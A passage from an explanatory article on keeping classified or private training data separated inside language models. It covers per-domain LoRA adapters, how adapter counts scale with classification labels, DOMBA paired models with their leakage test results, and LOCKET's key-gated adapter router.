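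If companies trained a model under the Pentagon's plan on all the data on a system-high Secret network, every user of that network would have the clearance the rule requires. But few of them would need to know everything in the training data, so the model would fail a version of the rule that included need-to-know.

### An adapter for each security domain

An adapter can keep what a model learns from secret documents separate from the rest of its weights. In the common design, called LoRA, developers leave the original table of weights θ₀ unchanged and train two much smaller tables, U and V. The model then computes with

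θ = θ₀ + UV

If θ₀ is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, it contains 16 million numbers. If U is 4,000 by 8 and V is 8 by 4,000, the adapter contains 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Everything the model learned from the secret documents is in the adapter, which is a separate file, so the office can label it and ordinary software can control which users it is loaded for.

Fleshman and Van Durme proposed an early system of this kind, AdapterSwap (2024), which was meant to control access and allow data to be removed. If each adapter covers one set of documents, removing data means retraining or deleting only the adapter that learned from it. *AC-LoRA* also keeps a separate adapter for each restricted dataset. It chooses among the adapters the user is allowed to use, based on how closely their documents match the question.

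Jayaraman and colleagues define a security domain as a set of records that all require the same credentials. They count a system as correct only if every answer comes only from the original model and from adapters for domains the user may access. The software looks up those domains from the login, and the user can't change them. This system-level safeguard holds even if the model outputs everything in the adapters it uses.

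Combining domains is harder, and Jayaraman and colleagues tried three designs:

- **Activate** trains one adapter per domain and averages the effects of all those the user may use. With more than two domains, the adapters interfered with one another so badly that performance collapsed.
- **Merge** combines the adapters in advance into a single one for each set of domains. It was more robust, but performance still fell as the number of domains grew.
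- **Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled documents for each set of domains. It performed best but required the most training.

Ana and Ben's office has four domains, one for each document, and each analyst may use three, which is already too many for Activate. With Union, the office would train one adapter on A, C and D for Ana and another on A, B and D for Ben. Anything Ana writes with her adapter would be Top Secret/Iraq, so to write a note that Ben may read, she would need a third adapter trained only on A and D.

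Jayaraman and colleagues suggest auditing such a system by asking the same question with two different sets of permissions. The answers should be much better when the user has access to the relevant domain. A large gap shows that the adapters work, but it doesn't show that the weaker answer reveals nothing. To prevent leaks, the office has to rely on the software to load the right files.

### How many adapters an office would need

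Because Union trains an adapter for each combination, n domains could require up to 2ⁿ of them. Classification labels limit this number, since a person's label determines which documents they may read. Going by labels alone, one adapter per label is enough. With four levels and ten compartments, the number of possible labels is

4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096

Storing the adapters would be the easy part. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's tests on small models, two adapters and the part that chooses between them took up about 66 megabytes, so 4,096 adapters of that size would fit on an ordinary disk. Training and updating them would be much more work. A Secret document in one compartment belongs in the training data of every adapter at Secret or Top Secret whose label includes that compartment. The other nine compartments may each be present or absent, so the document is used in

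2 × 2⁹ = 1,024 adapters

If an official withdraws the document or finds that its label is too low, the office has to retrain or delete up to 1,024 adapters. An Unclassified document with no compartment is in the training data for all 4,096. Each new compartment doubles the number of possible labels.

Real offices use far fewer labels. Sandhu's military lattice uses 21, and training an adapter for each would be feasible. Enforcing need-to-know could raise the number of adapters again, in the extreme case to one per person.

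### Paired models

Separate adapters also reduce the amount of data each one learns from. Segal and colleagues try to use all the documents while keeping each group's secrets from the others. Their system, DOMBA, works in four steps:

1. Developers divide the access levels into two halves that have no secrets in common.
2. They train one model on each half.
3. For a user with access to a particular level, they also train the other half's model on that level, so that both models have learned it.
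4. When the system writes an answer, it gives each possible next word a high probability only if both models do.

DOMBA first divides each word's probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities from the same model, which gives a relative score. It then takes the lower of the two models' scores for each word and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten possible next words. A model trained on C gives "closed" a probability of 91% and each of the other nine 1%. The second model, which hasn't learned about the port, gives every word 10%. A simple average would put "closed" at about 50%. DOMBA puts it at 15%, slightly above the second model's 10%, so it still leaks a little of the secret. Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far DOMBA can raise a word's relative score above either model's, and show that no other way of combining the two models can guarantee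 a lower one.

The tests used recipes and film reviews, treating each type of dish or each film as an access level. The first measure in the table, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The attack tried to tell an access level's secret ingredients or cast members from ordinary ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

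| System | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model for each access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA was almost as useful as the unprotected model and leaked much less. The separate models were worse at predicting text, but Segal and colleagues didn't need to test them for leaks because those models had never been trained on another level's material. DOMBA's scores above 0.5 show that some information still leaks. The tests used a 117-million-parameter model from 2018 and did not include users with access to several levels, like Ana and Ben. Running two models for every answer also takes more computation.

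The first step may be impossible in an intelligence office. A and C discuss the same Iraqi port, so they have to be in the same half. B can go in the other half, but a single report on Chinese investment in the port would connect the two compartments and force all three documents into one half. Top Secret reports also often repeat facts from Secret ones. If enough reports overlap in these ways, all the documents have to go in the same half.

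### Adapters that need a key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy's system, LOCKET, has one adapter trained on the original private data and another trained on a version with the personal details removed. The software places an authorized user's key at the start of the question as a single token, the unit of text a model reads. A small neural network called the router reads the model's internal state at that position and selects an adapter. The software then removes the key before the model answers. A user without a valid key gets the adapter trained without the personal details.

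The model's state at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it, so text later in the question can't affect the router, and a hidden instruction in a document can't switch adapters. The router also has few enough possible inputs to test them all. Shaaban and Elmahallawy placed each of the 128,259 tokens in one model's vocabulary at the start of a question, and only the key unlocked the original data. This is much stronger evidence than a low error rate on sample questions. They have not yet studied attackers who adapt to the router or try to recover the key from the model's behaviour.

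The protected adapter is the weaker part of the design. On the court cases, Qwen3-8B ranked the right name first 53% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it, while random choice would get 2%. Some of that 7.5% may be informed guessing. In another test, Llama-3.2-1B got 12% of the court names right with the protected adapter, only slightly more than the 8% it got with an adapter trained only on restaurant reviews and the 10% with one trained only on company emails.

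Removing names did little to hide which cases the adapter had learned from. The membership test scored 0.63 for the adapter trained on cleaned text, compared with 0.69 for the unprotected one. This would be a serious problem with classified reports. Cleaning C might remove the port's name and the date but leave the sentence saying that the port had closed. An adapter trained on the cleaned text should therefore keep the label Top Secret/Iraq until an official downgrades it. For users without a key, it would be safer to run the original model with no adapter.

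Anyone can use a stolen key until the office replaces it, and replacing it requires retraining only the router. LOCKET also can't stop a key holder from misusing the model. On a classified network, the software already has each user's label from the login, so it can load the right adapter without a key or router, as in the design from Jayaraman and colleagues.
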